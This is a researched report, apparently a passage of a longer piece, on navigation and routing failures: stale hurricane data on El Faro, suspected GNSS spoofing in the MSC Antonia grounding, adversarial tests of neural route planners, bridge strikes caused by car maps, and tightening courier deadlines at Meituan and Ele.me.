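The third mate phoned the captain twice shortly after 11 pm and suggested turning south. The second mate phoned at 1:20 am and suggested much the same. The captain kept to his course and did not come to the bridge until about 4 am. At 5:03 he compared the BVS file he had just downloaded with an advisory that had arrived at 4:47, and complained of "conflicting reports as to where the center of the storm is". The NTSB thought he most likely did not realise that the BVS data was almost 12 hours older than the advisory. According to Professional Mariner, the Coast Guard's inquiry found that none of the deck officers knew of the delay built into BVS.

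The newer data were not exact either. The 4:47 advisory put the hurricane 11 nautical miles from the ship, but later analysis put the distance at about 28. The Coast Guard inquiry also judged the official forecasts inaccurate. Even so, the NTSB believed the text advisories alone should have been enough to make the captain consider another route.

### How much the software mattered

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the captain did too little to avoid the hurricane, relied on outdated weather information and mustered the crew too late. It listed many contributing factors, including weak company oversight, the captain's failure to adequately consider his officers' suggestions, an open hatch, flooding, and the loss of propulsion. The delay in BVS is not on that list, although the NTSB found that the company had no effective training in the program.

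That seems a fair weighting, because the captain's plan was dangerous even on his own figures. Mariners at the time used a rule of thumb that widened the area to avoid by 100 nautical miles for each day of forecast. With the margin spread evenly over the day, the distance to keep from the storm's forecast centre is

$$d = r_{34} + 100\,\frac{h}{24}$$

where $r_{34}$ is the radius of winds of at least 34 knots and $h$ is the number of hours ahead. For a storm 18 hours away, $d$ is 75 nautical miles plus the radius of the strong winds. The captain planned to pass at 65.

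The NTSB thought the old data may partly explain the captain's confidence, since they showed a weaker storm in a less threatening place. But he had also heard the newer forecast by phone from an officer who had worked out how close the ship would come to the storm, and he did not change his mind. A month earlier he had avoided another storm by taking a route that added 160 nautical miles, or about eight hours at El Faro's usual 20 knots. The NTSB found no direct evidence that the company pressed him to keep to the schedule this time, but thought the schedule itself could have influenced him.

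### MSC Antonia: what the tracks show

On 10 May 2025, the 304-metre container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea on its way to Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Nobody was hurt. Most of what outsiders know about the accident comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity, position and course. The position normally comes from the ship's own satellite receiver.

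Before MSC Antonia ran aground, its AIS positions jumped over long distances and at one point put it about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim* (2025) reports that the day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), which collects reports from merchant ships, had warned of interference lasting up to several hours between Jeddah and Port Sudan. Together, the position jumps and the warning are strong evidence that something was disturbing satellite positioning around the ship.

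The claim that the disturbance caused the grounding is an inference, made mainly by companies that sell ship-tracking data. Windward attributed the accident to spoofing within three days (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). Pole Star Global agreed two days later, after reviewing the AIS data (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, quoting its analyst). Neither firm cited the ship's voyage data recorder, its radar record or its crew.

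The most dramatic evidence, a position 80 km inland, is the least helpful in explaining the accident because no navigator would believe it. An error of a mile or two would be much more dangerous because it would look normal, but showing that the crew steered by one would require records from the bridge.

Even the location of the grounding is uncertain. The claims specialist WK Webster put the ship about 20 nautical miles northwest of Jeddah, according to Shipping Telegraph's *MSC Antonia still stranded after running aground off Jeddah*. The consultant Lars Jensen, using AIS data, put it about 100 nautical miles south, according to Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident*. Pole Star considered the ship's southern positions false, so the interference may have produced Jensen's figure. It could also have produced the stop in Sudan that appears in the tracking data, since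 the shipping line's schedule had the ship coming from Malta.

The shipping line MSC has not publicly confirmed that interference caused the grounding, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. The shipowners' association BIMCO writes that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. No official investigation report appears to be public.

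Interference near an accident did not necessarily cause it. Five weeks after MSC Antonia ran aground, the tanker Front Eagle collided with another tanker off the United Arab Emirates after false signals had affected it several times. The signals played no part in the collision, according to *Going dark*, a briefing by the law firm HFW. Interference is a plausible explanation for MSC Antonia's grounding, and perhaps the likeliest, but the public evidence does not rule out a steering fault or an ordinary navigation error. MSC Antonia was in Jeddah until 18 June and reached Singapore on 3 July, according to its AIS record in Timsen (2025), *Container ship ran aground off Jeddah due to suspected GPS spoofing*.

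### How a receiver computes a false position

Spoofing can falsify the time as well as the position (Royal Institute of Navigation, 2025). People often confuse it with jamming, which only blocks the signals. Pole Star's analyst called the MSC Antonia case jamming but described fake signals, which would be spoofing.

A receiver finds its position by timing signals from several satellites. For satellite $i$, the measured distance is

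$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,b$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the receiver's position, $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the position of satellite $i$, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the error in the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A signal that arrives one microsecond late adds 300 metres to the measured distance. If a spoofer sets the delays of all the fake signals to match one false position, that position satisfies the equations, and a basic receiver will show it without warning. The same method can mislead road navigation.

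Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing because the position usually disappears or the receiver raises an alarm. But jamming can also leave gaps and erratic jumps in a ship's track, so people ashore can't always tell from the track which of the two happened.

The false position then reaches other equipment. In May 2025, ships near the Strait of Hormuz reported interference with electronic charts, AIS, distress-radio stations and the radar function that tracks other vessels, according to *Important GNSS interference* by the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships on security in the region. Satellite signals also set ships' clocks and help control radar equipment, according to the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026).

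### From the ship to planners ashore

AIS carries the error to other ships and to tracking services, which sell the data to ports, traders and insurers. In March 2026, the tracking platform MarineTraffic showed ships off the United Arab Emirates sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Its analysts compared the tracks with the ships' reported headings and found that the tracks were false. Kpler, an energy data firm, said it was filtering out false strait crossings and port calls. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes both cases.

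A false position can throw off a ship's arrival forecast. Suppose a ship is 240 nautical miles from port and sailing at 16 knots, so it will arrive in 15 hours. If its reported position is 80 miles too close to port, the forecast becomes 10 hours. If the berth will not be free for 15 hours, fuel-saving software may advise slowing to 10.7 knots. At that speed, the ship would actually need 22.5 hours and would arrive 7.5 hours late. The crew could catch the mistake if they knew their true position, but a port planner who sees only the AIS track could not.

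False positions can also cause legal trouble. HFW knows of cases in which spoofing made ships appear to be ashore in Iran. Tracking databases then flagged the owners, who had to pay to prove where the ships had been. Some AIS tracks may be false even without interference with satellite signals, because a transmitter can broadcast invented data. On 23 November 2026, an Iranian tanker with no previous track appeared to have sailed past a US naval blockade, but gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) calls the voyage unlikely.

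Crews who switch AIS off avoid broadcasting false positions, but they also disappear from other ships' displays and from traffic counts. Software that estimates congestion from AIS could then show a crowded anchorage as half empty.

### How common interference has become

The best official figure is from JMIC (2026), which counted more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. The events, reported in its 9 March advisory, occurred across the Persian Gulf, the Strait of Hormuz and the Gulf of Oman and affected several hundred ships and other maritime assets. Windward counted more than 1,100 ships in one day, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*. The university laboratory gives about 1,000. These counts do not necessarily conflict, because they may cover different days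 and one event can affect many ships.

Official descriptions of the interference in 2025 are mostly qualitative. In May, JMIC reported above-normal interference in both the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, and saw no link between the two areas. SOFX's *Hormuz shipping faces unseen threat from signal jamming* cites a Windward figure of nearly 1,000 ships affected each day from 15 to 18 June. In October, Qatar stopped all navigation in its waters because of faults in satellite positioning, and took five days to lift the last restrictions.

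The interference has continued. JMIC (2026) reported recurring interference in the Gulf on 24 September, and in November *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) put the number of affected ships near Hormuz at up to 1,000 a day. There has been much less interference near the United States, but seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, experienced it one night in January 2026, according to *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026).

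Accidents are much rarer than GNSS interference. The press linked at least two collisions and groundings to interference in 2025, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf*. That number is probably incomplete, and it may include cases like MSC Antonia, where the link is unproven.

### Checking the age of data and the truth of a position

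Stale data were correct at an earlier time, so they look normal and are consistent with one another, but their date can reveal the problem. On El Faro, an officer could have compared the issue time of the storm data in each BVS file with the latest Sat-C printout, which would have shown that all seven files were out of date. The time of the email would not have helped, because a file that had just arrived could contain an advisory issued six hours earlier.

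Software can make the same comparison. A fixed age limit is simpler but works less well. If BVS had warned about storm data more than six and a half hours old, it would have flagged six of the seven files. It would have missed the one downloaded at 11:24 am on 30 September, even though a newer advisory had come out half an hour earlier.

Checking the date does not reveal spoofing, because the receiver gives each false position a plausible current time. The crew need a measurement that does not depend on satellites, such as a radar range, a visual bearing or the water depth. If the electronic chart shows a headland 5.0 nautical miles away but the radar measures 6.2, the ship's displayed position is wrong by at least 1.2 miles, assuming the radar is right and the headland is correctly charted.

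In March 2026, JMIC advised checking satellite positions against radar ranges and visual bearings, and putting more people on the bridge in narrow waters. In an earlier note, it warned crews not to rely entirely on electronic navigation or the autopilot. Radar can't detect a submerged reef, and a low coast may give a poor echo. Some of what a radar screen displays, such as the AIS positions of other ships, comes from satellite receivers, so an officer has to know which parts are independent of satellite data.

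A program can test whether each new position is physically possible. A ship at 16 knots covers 1.6 nautical miles in six minutes, so a jump of 80 km in that time is false. But if a spoofer moves the position by only 0.1 nautical miles every six minutes, the apparent speed changes by no more than 1 knot, which an ocean current could also explain. After two hours, the error would be 2 nautical miles.

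Better receivers would help. Todd Humphreys of the Texas laboratory says many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, which he considers 15 years out of date. Receivers that use several satellite systems can still be disrupted, as the interference that JMIC reported in May 2025 affected equipment that used the American, European and Russian systems together. BIMCO points to another option, positioning from communications satellites in low orbit, whose stronger signals are harder to jam.

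### Whether crews are ready

HFW explains that officers should navigate mainly by eye and radar, with AIS as a secondary aid, and that interference could not be expected to reduce a ship's liability for a collision during spoofing. Inside GNSS writes that, in practice, most commercial ships rely heavily on satellite positions, and crews often don't check them against another source.

There is little evidence about training. Harding reported in November 2026 that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, which suggests that the companies thought these skills had weakened. The Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed more than 100 experts and 300 captains for its report on interference, according to GPS World's *RIN report*. Such a survey can show what captains have experienced, but measuring their skill would require simulator tests with a false position that drifts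 slowly.

The El Faro case shows that general training may not be enough. The captain had 24 years of experience and had taken three courses in managing a bridge team, the last in 2003. The rules did not require him to study advanced meteorology again after he qualified. He most needed to know that the storm positions in BVS were usually six hours old on delivery, which a label on the screen could have shown.

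### What AI voyage planning changes

Neither ship is known to have been steered by a learned model. BVS was labeled "voyage optimization", but on El Faro it plotted official forecasts and the officers chose the course. In the MSC Antonia case, the learned models were probably ashore, where Windward, which describes its business as maritime AI, used anomaly-detection algorithms to examine the ship's track afterwards.

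A newer voyage-planning tool may use machine learning to estimate a ship's fuel use from past voyages, and then search for the cheapest route and speed. In simple terms, it minimises

$$F = \sum_k f(v_k, w_k)\,\Delta t_k$$

where $f$ is the learned estimate of fuel burned per hour, $v_k$ is the speed on leg $k$, $w_k$ is the forecast weather there and $\Delta t_k$ is the time the leg takes. If the forecast puts a hurricane in the wrong place, $w_k$ is too mild on the legs that really cross it, and the cheapest route may run through the storm. A more accurate $f$ does not correct this. False positions in old tracks can also distort $f$ itself, because they make ships appear to have sailed faster or slower than they did.

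Such a tool could also hide disagreement between forecasts. El Faro's captain saw that two storm positions did not match, although he misread the reason. A program that merges several forecasts into one recommended route may not show the officer that they conflict. The risk grows if the route goes straight to the autopilot, because no one then has to accept it first.

However, software is well suited to the checks that El Faro's officers missed. It could fetch the latest advisory, reject any superseded one, and widen the area to avoid as the data age. At the rate in the old rule of thumb, a 12-hour-old forecast would add 50 nautical miles. The software could also compare the satellite position with radar and stop giving advice when the two don't match.

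Regulation has so far focused on ships that can operate with little or no crew. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a non-mandatory code for autonomous ships, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*. The code may well not cover programs that only advise a human captain, as BVS did. A shipping company that buys such a program can still ask the supplier how old each input may be when the route appears, and what the officer will see if the satellite position is wrong.

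## Misled route planners: laboratory attacks, false traffic and low bridges

A delivery truck may have dozens of stops, and a program has to put them in order. Most such programs are classical solvers. A typical one starts with a complete set of routes, makes a small change such as swapping two customers, and keeps the change if it shortens the total distance, repeating this thousands of times. Researchers have also trained neural networks to plan routes, and experiments since 2021 have shown that small changes to a list of stops can mislead them. On real roads, a more familiar failure is a truck following a map made for cars and hitting a low bridge, which requires neither an attacker nor machine learning.

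### How a neural planner builds a route

Jian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRCM*, describe a common design, which builds a route one stop at a time. At each step, a neural network scores the customers, given their locations, their orders and the route so far. The program then rules out any customer who has already had a visit or whose order exceeds the truck's remaining capacity. If $F_t$ is the set of choices left at step $t$ and $u_t(j)$ is the score of choice $j$, the probability of choosing $j$ is

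$$p_t(j)=\frac{e^{u_t(j)}}{\sum_{k\in F_t} e^{u_t(k)}}$$

If three choices remain, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program can pick the most likely one, add it to the route and score the rest again. One of the choices is the depot, and picking it ends the current route and starts the next.

Training rewards the network for short routes, so it learns which choices tend to produce them. In its basic form, the planner never changes an early choice, though it can build several versions of a route and keep the shortest. A classical solver can undo a poor early choice because it repeatedly changes complete routes and measures the results.

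The neural planner's advantage is speed. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, tested planners on 1,000 problems with 100 customers each. A neural planner called POMO took about six seconds on a graphics processor, while a leading classical solver took 6.6 minutes.

People write the rules for excluding customers, and the network does not learn them. In this design, the rules cover only past visits and capacity, so a customer stays among the choices even if the truck is too tall to pass under a bridge on the way.

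### Attacks on neural planners in 2021 and 2024

Researchers measure a planner by its gap, the percentage by which its route is longer than the best known one:

$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{L - L^*}{L^*}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the planner's route and $L^*$ is the length of the best one. A gap of 2% adds 2 km to a 100 km route.

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a network that predicted which pairs of stops the best tour would join. When they added five stops to a 20-stop tour, the network's tours were more than 2% longer than the best possible ones. A simple hand-written rule produces tours 2.3% longer than the best on unaltered problems, so the attack left the network roughly as good as that rule.

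To measure the gap, the researchers had to know the best tour after each addition, which normally means solving the problem again. They avoided this by adding stops only where the answer was certain. Inserting a new stop $Z$ between neighbouring stops $P$ and $Q$ lengthens the tour by

$$\Delta = d(P,Z) + d(Z,Q) - d(P,Q)$$

If $P$ and $Q$ are 5 km apart and $Z$ is 3 km from one and 4 km from the other, the detour is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 km. If the detour between every other pair of stops is longer, the best new tour is the old one with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$. The additions therefore kept the old stops in the same order but still misled the network.

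A second network in the same study predicted only whether a tour within a given length existed. On problems with 20 to 40 stops, five additions caused it to give the wrong answer in most cases where such a tour existed. Both attacks assumed that the attacker knew the network's internal numbers.

Three years later, Zhou and colleagues tested larger problems. They altered details such as the positions of the stops, using the network's gradient to find the most damaging changes, as in the attacks on maintenance models. They also trained three copies of the planner together on a mix of ordinary and altered problems. In use, all three copies solve each problem and the program keeps the shortest result. The table gives the average gaps.

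| Problem | One planner, ordinary problems | One planner, attacked | Three planners, ordinary problems | Three planners, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tour, 100 stops | 0.14% | 35.8% | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| One tour, 200 stops | 0.74% | 63.5% | 0.61% | 0.95% |
| Vehicle routing, 100 customers | 1.21% | 3.98% | 1.07% | 0.77% |
| Vehicle routing, 200 customers | 2.12% | 16.2% | 2.03% | 1.20% |

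One classical solver, LKH3, had a gap of 0.54% on the ordinary 100-customer problems and 0.34% on the altered ones. The altered problems were therefore not especially hard in themselves, and the weakness was specific to the neural planner.

Most of the protection came from training on altered problems, which also works with a single planner. This training alone cut the gap on attacked 100-stop tours to 0.33%, but it raised the gap on ordinary ones from 0.14% to 0.37%. Training three planners together avoided this increase but took three times as much computing. Like the retrained bearing models, the planners were tested only against the kind of attack they had trained on.

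The word "attack" is also slightly misleading. Zhou and colleagues point out that there may be no real attacker, since any list of stops is a valid problem and genuine orders could produce an awkward one. But a search for the worst case will find gaps that ordinary business rarely produces. When the researchers tested the unprotected planner on unfamiliar arrangements with twice as many stops as it had trained on, the gap stayed below 3%.

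### What work in 2026 adds

*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the attacks to planners that optimize for several goals at once. For example, a carrier might want to keep total distance low without giving any driver a very long round. Such a planner produces a set of compromises, and the gap measures how much worse that set is overall than a classical method's set. On vehicle routing with two goals and 100 customers, the attack raised one planner's gap to 4.32%.

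The same researchers retrained four planners on attacked problems and tested them on customers grouped in clusters. Before retraining, the planners were 0.9% to 2.8% worse than the classical baseline on 100-customer problems. After retraining, they were 0.3% to 2.2% better, and they finished in less than a minute, compared with four hours for the baseline. This is good evidence that the training helps with unfamiliar patterns of customers, but weaker evidence that it protects against a new attack, because the clusters were not designed to mislead the retrained planners.

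Planners in this family have improved only modestly on ordinary problems. Jian and colleagues built on POMO, the planner that Zhou and colleagues attacked in 2024 and that the 2026 attack study also builds on. They added an estimate of which customers belong on the same truck, which cut the gap on 100-customer problems from 2.11% to 1.99%. With a more thorough search, their method still helped at 100 customers but did worse than the original planner at 50.

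The generated problems in Jian and colleagues' tests use straight lines between customers instead of roads, so they contain no bridges, tunnels or school streets. An attack on such a problem can make a route longer, but the result can't show whether the route would be dangerous to drive.

### A false traffic jam in Berlin

Planners on real roads also need travel times, which someone can falsify without access to the planner. In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video in which a handcart carrying 99 smartphones through Berlin made Google Maps show traffic jams on nearly empty streets. He confirmed that the stunt was real in Android Authority's interview *One year, 99 phones* (2020), which also reports that others later got the same effect with as few as 20 phones.

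The demonstration was a one-day art performance rather than a controlled study. Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award* credits the work with sending cars another way, but nobody seems to have counted them. According to Android Authority (2020), the false jam appeared only while the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty, presumably because passing cars would have reported normal speeds. Google replied that in some regions it could already tell cars from motorcycles. The performance is nearly seven years old and does not show whether the same trick would work now.

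Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, when he noticed that Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam where people were walking and there were no cars. A crowd leaving a stadium might unintentionally have the same effect on a delivery round.

A false traffic jam makes one road look slower to a route planner, so the other roads look better. How much harm this does depends on those other roads.

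### Drivers who followed false directions

Spoofing can falsify a truck's position, as it can a ship's. A false position seems easier for a truck driver to notice than for a ship's officer, because the navigation system will soon direct the driver to turn where there is no road. In 2018, Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested whether drivers would notice false directions that matched the roads around them (*All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*).

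Forty people, 20 in the United States and 20 in China, took part in what they thought was a test of driving software. Each was to make the same delivery up to four times in a driving simulator, in a city they did not know. Thirty-eight (95%) followed the directions to the wrong destination every time. The other two noticed that they were on a highway while the map showed a local road, and one of them also checked the street names.

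Nearly everyone in the study noticed that the satellite signal disappeared for about half a minute, but they carried on. Most had seen navigation fail before, so a brief failure did not seem suspicious. This may be the most useful finding for freight, since drivers who work near interference or in cities with tall buildings will have seen even more such failures.

The 95% figure comes from one route in one unfamiliar city. Half of the participants had a computer science background, and 22 had been driving for less than three years. They steered with a keyboard and mouse, and one remarked that nobody fears a crash in a game. A professional driver on a regular round would probably notice spoofing sooner. The study tested whether drivers notice spoofing and did not measure how often anyone attempts it on real roads.

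### Counting bridge strikes

Accidental misdirection is much better documented. Vehicles struck railway bridges in Britain 1,706 times in 2025/26, according to *Mind the height* by Network Rail, which runs most of the country's rail infrastructure. Network Rail puts the cost of delays, cancellations and repairs at about £13.25 million, which works out at nearly £7,800 a strike. One bridge, in Hinckley, Leicestershire, was struck 26 times.

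Network Rail (2025) recorded 1,666 bridge strikes in 2024/25, 8.75% more than the year before. Better reporting could explain some of the increase.

Official US figures are less complete. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Strikes on Low Clearance Bridges by Over-Height Trucks in New York State* (2013) reports about 200 strikes a year, most on parkways or local roads that ban trucks. Texas had about a hundred reported strikes in 2018, according to Route Fifty's *Trucks vs. Bridges* (2019). Both counts are probably too low. In a survey for the National Academies' *Prevention and Mitigation of Bridge and Tunnel Strikes* (2025), 18 respondents, or 72%, agreed that strikes are underreported.

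### How many strikes come from navigation

Only New York has an official figure for the share of overpass strikes attributed to GPS guidance. Newsday's *Officials* cites state transport department data that put it at 81% for commercial vehicles. In 2012, Senator Charles Schumer quoted 80%, from a 2009 study, according to Claims Journal's *New York Senator Calls for GPS Standards for Trucks* (2012). The two figures may well have the same origin.

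At 200 strikes a year, 81% would be about 160. But New York is unusual because its parkways, built largely in the 1930s and 1940s, have low bridges designed for cars. A truck driver following a car map can easily end up on a parkway, and State Police and trucking representatives told Newsday that most of the drivers came from other states and did not know the roads. Britain has no comparable network, so the 81% cannot simply be applied to Network Rail's 1,706 strikes, and Network Rail's headline figures do not include a breakdown by cause.

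It is also unclear what "caused by GPS guidance" means. If four in five truck drivers have navigation switched on, then four in five bridge strikes would involve it even if it made no difference. To show an effect, researchers would need police records of which device the driver used, whether it was made for trucks and what vehicle height the driver had entered, along with the same details for drivers who did not hit a bridge.

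In later evidence, the National Academies' respondents agreed that strikes are mainly due to driver error, such as measuring the load wrongly. Jeff Purdy of the Federal Highway Administration, speaking at a webinar reported by The Trucker, also mentioned badly loaded trucks and equipment faults. These explanations overlap with the New York figure, because a driver who follows a car app's bad route past a height sign has also made an error. One agency may record that strike under navigation and another under driver error.

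Network Rail research cited in *Bridge strikes*, by Northern Ireland's public transport operator Translink, found that strikes peak in October and November, perhaps because of darker evenings and extra deliveries before Christmas. This pattern doesn't show whether navigation is to blame. Darkness makes signs harder to see, but extra deliveries put more drivers on unfamiliar roads, where they rely on navigation.

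At least some bridge strikes begin with a map app meant for cars. After a truck hit the Glenridge Road bridge in Glenville, New York, the driver told the state transport department that the route came from GPS. CDLLife's *New York State DOT says semi truck driver was following GPS* quotes the department as saying that most consumer map apps do not account for a vehicle's height. They give the fastest route, which is not always the safest for a tall truck.

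Authorities have responded mostly with advice. In 2013 the US trucking regulator announced recommendations on using navigation devices and added the subject to training for new drivers, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Announces Steps to Reduce GPS-Caused Bridge Strikes* (2013). New York legislators have since proposed a statewide list of bridge clearances, Land Line reports. Such a list would help mapmakers as well as drivers.

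### A route with a missing height limit

Suppose a truck is 13.5 feet tall, a common height in the United States, and three roads lead from its depot to a store.

| Road | Driving time | Lowest bridge | Clearance in the map data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station Road | 12 minutes | 12 feet | Blank |
| Main road | 16 minutes | 15 feet | 15 feet |
| Ring road | 22 minutes | 16 feet | 16 feet |

If the map's clearance entry is blank and the software treats that as "no limit", the planner chooses Station Road because it is the quickest permitted route. That would be correct for a car, but the bridge there is 18 inches too low for the truck. If the map held the true clearance, the planner would choose the main road, which takes four minutes longer.

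The program that puts the stops in order may be unable to catch this, because it often receives only a table of travel times between stops. If another program calculated the table from a car map, the entry for this trip is 12 minutes, with no information about the bridge.

A safer rule is to close a road to tall trucks if the map lacks the clearance of any bridge on it, until someone has checked. If a truck costs £1 a minute to run, the detour costs £4. At Network Rail's average cost of nearly £7,800 a strike, the detour pays for itself if the chance of a strike on Station Road is above about 1 in 2,000. That average excludes the costs of damage to the truck and its load and of any injuries, so the detour is worth making at even lower odds. The map has to distinguish a bridge of unknown clearance from a road with no bridge, or the rule would close most of the network.

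If a false jam makes the main road look ten minutes slower, a planner with complete clearance data picks the ring road and the truck loses six minutes. If the false jam instead adds five minutes to Station Road, a planner with the blank clearance entry picks the main road, and the false data happen to protect the truck.

### When a bad route is dangerous

A planning error only costs money if every road the planner might choose is safe for the truck and its load. The attacked planner whose tours were 36% too long would waste a lot of fuel, but a dispatcher would probably notice, and the trucks would still be on roads they could use. A missing limit, such as a bridge height, is worse even when it saves time, because the route looks good on every measure the carrier is likely to check.

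Errors in estimated driving time can be dangerous as well as costly. A false traffic jam makes the estimate too long, so a plan that keeps the driver within legal hours will still do so on the road. If a real jam is missing from the data, the estimate is too short, and a tired driver may not have reached the depot by the end of a shift. A delay also matters more if the load is medicine than if it is furniture.

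The risk also depends on which road a vehicle is diverted to. A false report of a jam on a bypass could send a fuel tanker through a town centre. If no rule bars tankers there, the route is legal and only slightly longer, but it takes the load close to far more people.

Spoofing is harder to contain because the software checks the limits of the road at the false position, not the road the truck is on. Even with a perfect list of clearances, a device could guide a truck under a low bridge while showing it on another street. The driver could still read the height sign, but when Zeng and colleagues asked their US participants what they relied on, 13 mentioned voice prompts and only 6 mentioned text such as street names.

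Drivers who reach a bridge that is too low for their vehicle do not always hit it, since many presumably see the sign, stop and reverse out. Translink warns that bridge strikes can seriously injure or kill people, and engineers have to inspect the bridge after every strike. The New York department says low bridges have signs, warnings and flashing lights, but these did not prevent the strike in Glenville.

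Texas has installed 20 systems that detect over-height vehicles with light beams and warn their drivers, and Virginia uses similar ones, according to Route Fifty. The systems check the truck's actual height, so they work whether the error comes from a map made for cars, a badly loaded trailer, a wrong height typed into the navigation device or a false position. They protect only the bridges that have them, and they must be far enough ahead of the bridge for the driver to turn off. Virginia's signs direct drivers to the nearest exit or pull-off area.

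## Courier deadlines that tightened over time: Meituan and Ele.me

Route planners usually estimate travel times from past trips. If drivers speed to meet a schedule, the recorded times are shorter, and the next schedule may allow even less time. Critics say this happened at Meituan and Ele.me (now Taobao Flash Sale), China's two main meal delivery platforms, whose riders use electric scooters. If so, it was a case of optimisation drift, because the platforms kept cutting delivery times without measuring what riders did to meet them.

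Learned models estimate how long a delivery will take. Scheduling software assigns the orders, and managers decide what happens to riders who are late.

### How an order gets a deadline

A delivery app shows an arrival time before the customer pays, when nobody knows which rider will take the order or by what route. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UME*, describe a neural network that makes this estimate for Keeta, Meituan's international platform. It uses the delivery distance, the number of idle riders nearby and recent orders in the area. In established cities it also uses each restaurant's average preparation time and regional traffic speeds. New cities lack this history, so part of the network works without it. The researchers warn that a system that relies heavily on historical averages is fragile in severe weather.

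*STTM* (2024) says Ele.me has used neural networks for the same task. The paper itself predicts the average delivery time for a whole business district.

The designers of such a model choose how much each kind of error counts in training. A summary of an article by Meituan's engineers describes a rule that penalises lateness more than earliness. If $D$ is the predicted time and $T$ the actual one, the penalty is

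$$L = \begin{cases} 1.2\,(D-T) & \text{if the meal arrives early} \\ 1.8\,(T-D) & \text{if it arrives late} \end{cases}$$

The average penalty is lowest when 60% of meals arrive before the predicted time, because $0.6 \times 1.2 = 0.4 \times 1.8$. For 100 similar past deliveries, the model would therefore choose roughly the 60th fastest time. The system then adds minutes based on the order's distance and price and the model's uncertainty. Both steps typically make the estimate longer than a simple average of past trips.

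Next, the platform has to choose a rider. In 2019 the Meituan algorithm expert Wang Shengyao explained that the system looks for the closest rider with the most direct route, and usually gives that rider three to five orders at once. His talk is described in an investigation by the Chinese magazine Renwu, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. Five orders mean five pickups and five deliveries. Since each pickup must come before its delivery, there are $10!/2^5 = 113{,}400$ possible sequences. (The translation gives 11,000, probably because it lost a zero.)

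Meituan also predicts which route a rider will take. The model in *MRGRP* (2025) learned from 10 million real courier routes, and its predictions cut the average error in estimated arrival times by about 15%. But if riders save time by going the wrong way down a street, a model trained on their routes can learn to predict wrong-way trips.

### What Renwu reported in 2020

Renwu spent six months on its investigation and interviewed about 30 riders, all under pseudonyms. A former Meituan station manager told the magazine how the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had changed:

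| Year | Time allowed for 3 km |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 minutes |
| 2017 | 45 minutes |
| 2018 | 38 minutes |

These figures come from one person's account, but other evidence also suggests that delivery times got shorter. Renwu reported that the industry's average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019. In October 2019, an Ele.me rider in Beijing had his time limit for a two-kilometre delivery cut from 32 minutes to 30. A summary of another article by Meituan's engineers credits the company's AI with cutting delivery times from about an hour to about half an hour.

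A scooter travelling at 25 km/h, the limit in the national standard since April 2019, covers three kilometres in just over seven of the 38 minutes allowed. Riders spend most of the time waiting for food, delivering other orders and getting into buildings. One rider waited 40 minutes for a restaurant to cook a soup, and another described queuing for half an hour to enter a tower in Chongqing. Riders can't shorten these waits, so they try to recover the time on the road.

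Freelance riders lost half the delivery fee if they were even a minute late. A rider in Hunan, apparently attached to a station, lost 0.1 yuan per order if fewer than 98% of deliveries were on time, and 0.2 yuan below 97%. In one city, a freelance rider who completed 200 orders in a week with 97% on time earned a bonus of 220 yuan, but would have lost all of it with a seventh late delivery. Stations also competed with each other, and the lowest-ranked 10% in each region risked closure every year.

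The navigation created a separate problem. One rider had a screenshot of directions that sent him against traffic for nearly two kilometres. A video blogger who worked briefly for Meituan found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore one-way streets, and based the delivery time on that route. This is similar to routing a truck with a map made for cars, and it can produce an impossible deadline on a rider's first day, without any feedback from earlier trips.

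### What is known about the loop

The claim that riders' own speed led the system to allow less time comes from Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. She told the magazine that when riders go faster, they add more "short-duration data". The algorithm learns from this data that everyone is getting quicker, so it cuts the time allowed again. Her explanation appears in the Chinese original, 人物 (2020), but not in the English translation.

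Several parts of this explanation are well supported. The time allowed fell, lateness cost riders money, and many riders said they broke traffic laws to be on time. The companies' papers show that their models learn from past deliveries. The claim that this learning caused the deadlines to fall is still an inference. Sun had spoken to programmers and nearly a hundred riders, but the platforms' algorithm teams refused to discuss the system with Renwu, and one Meituan engineer called it a trade secret.

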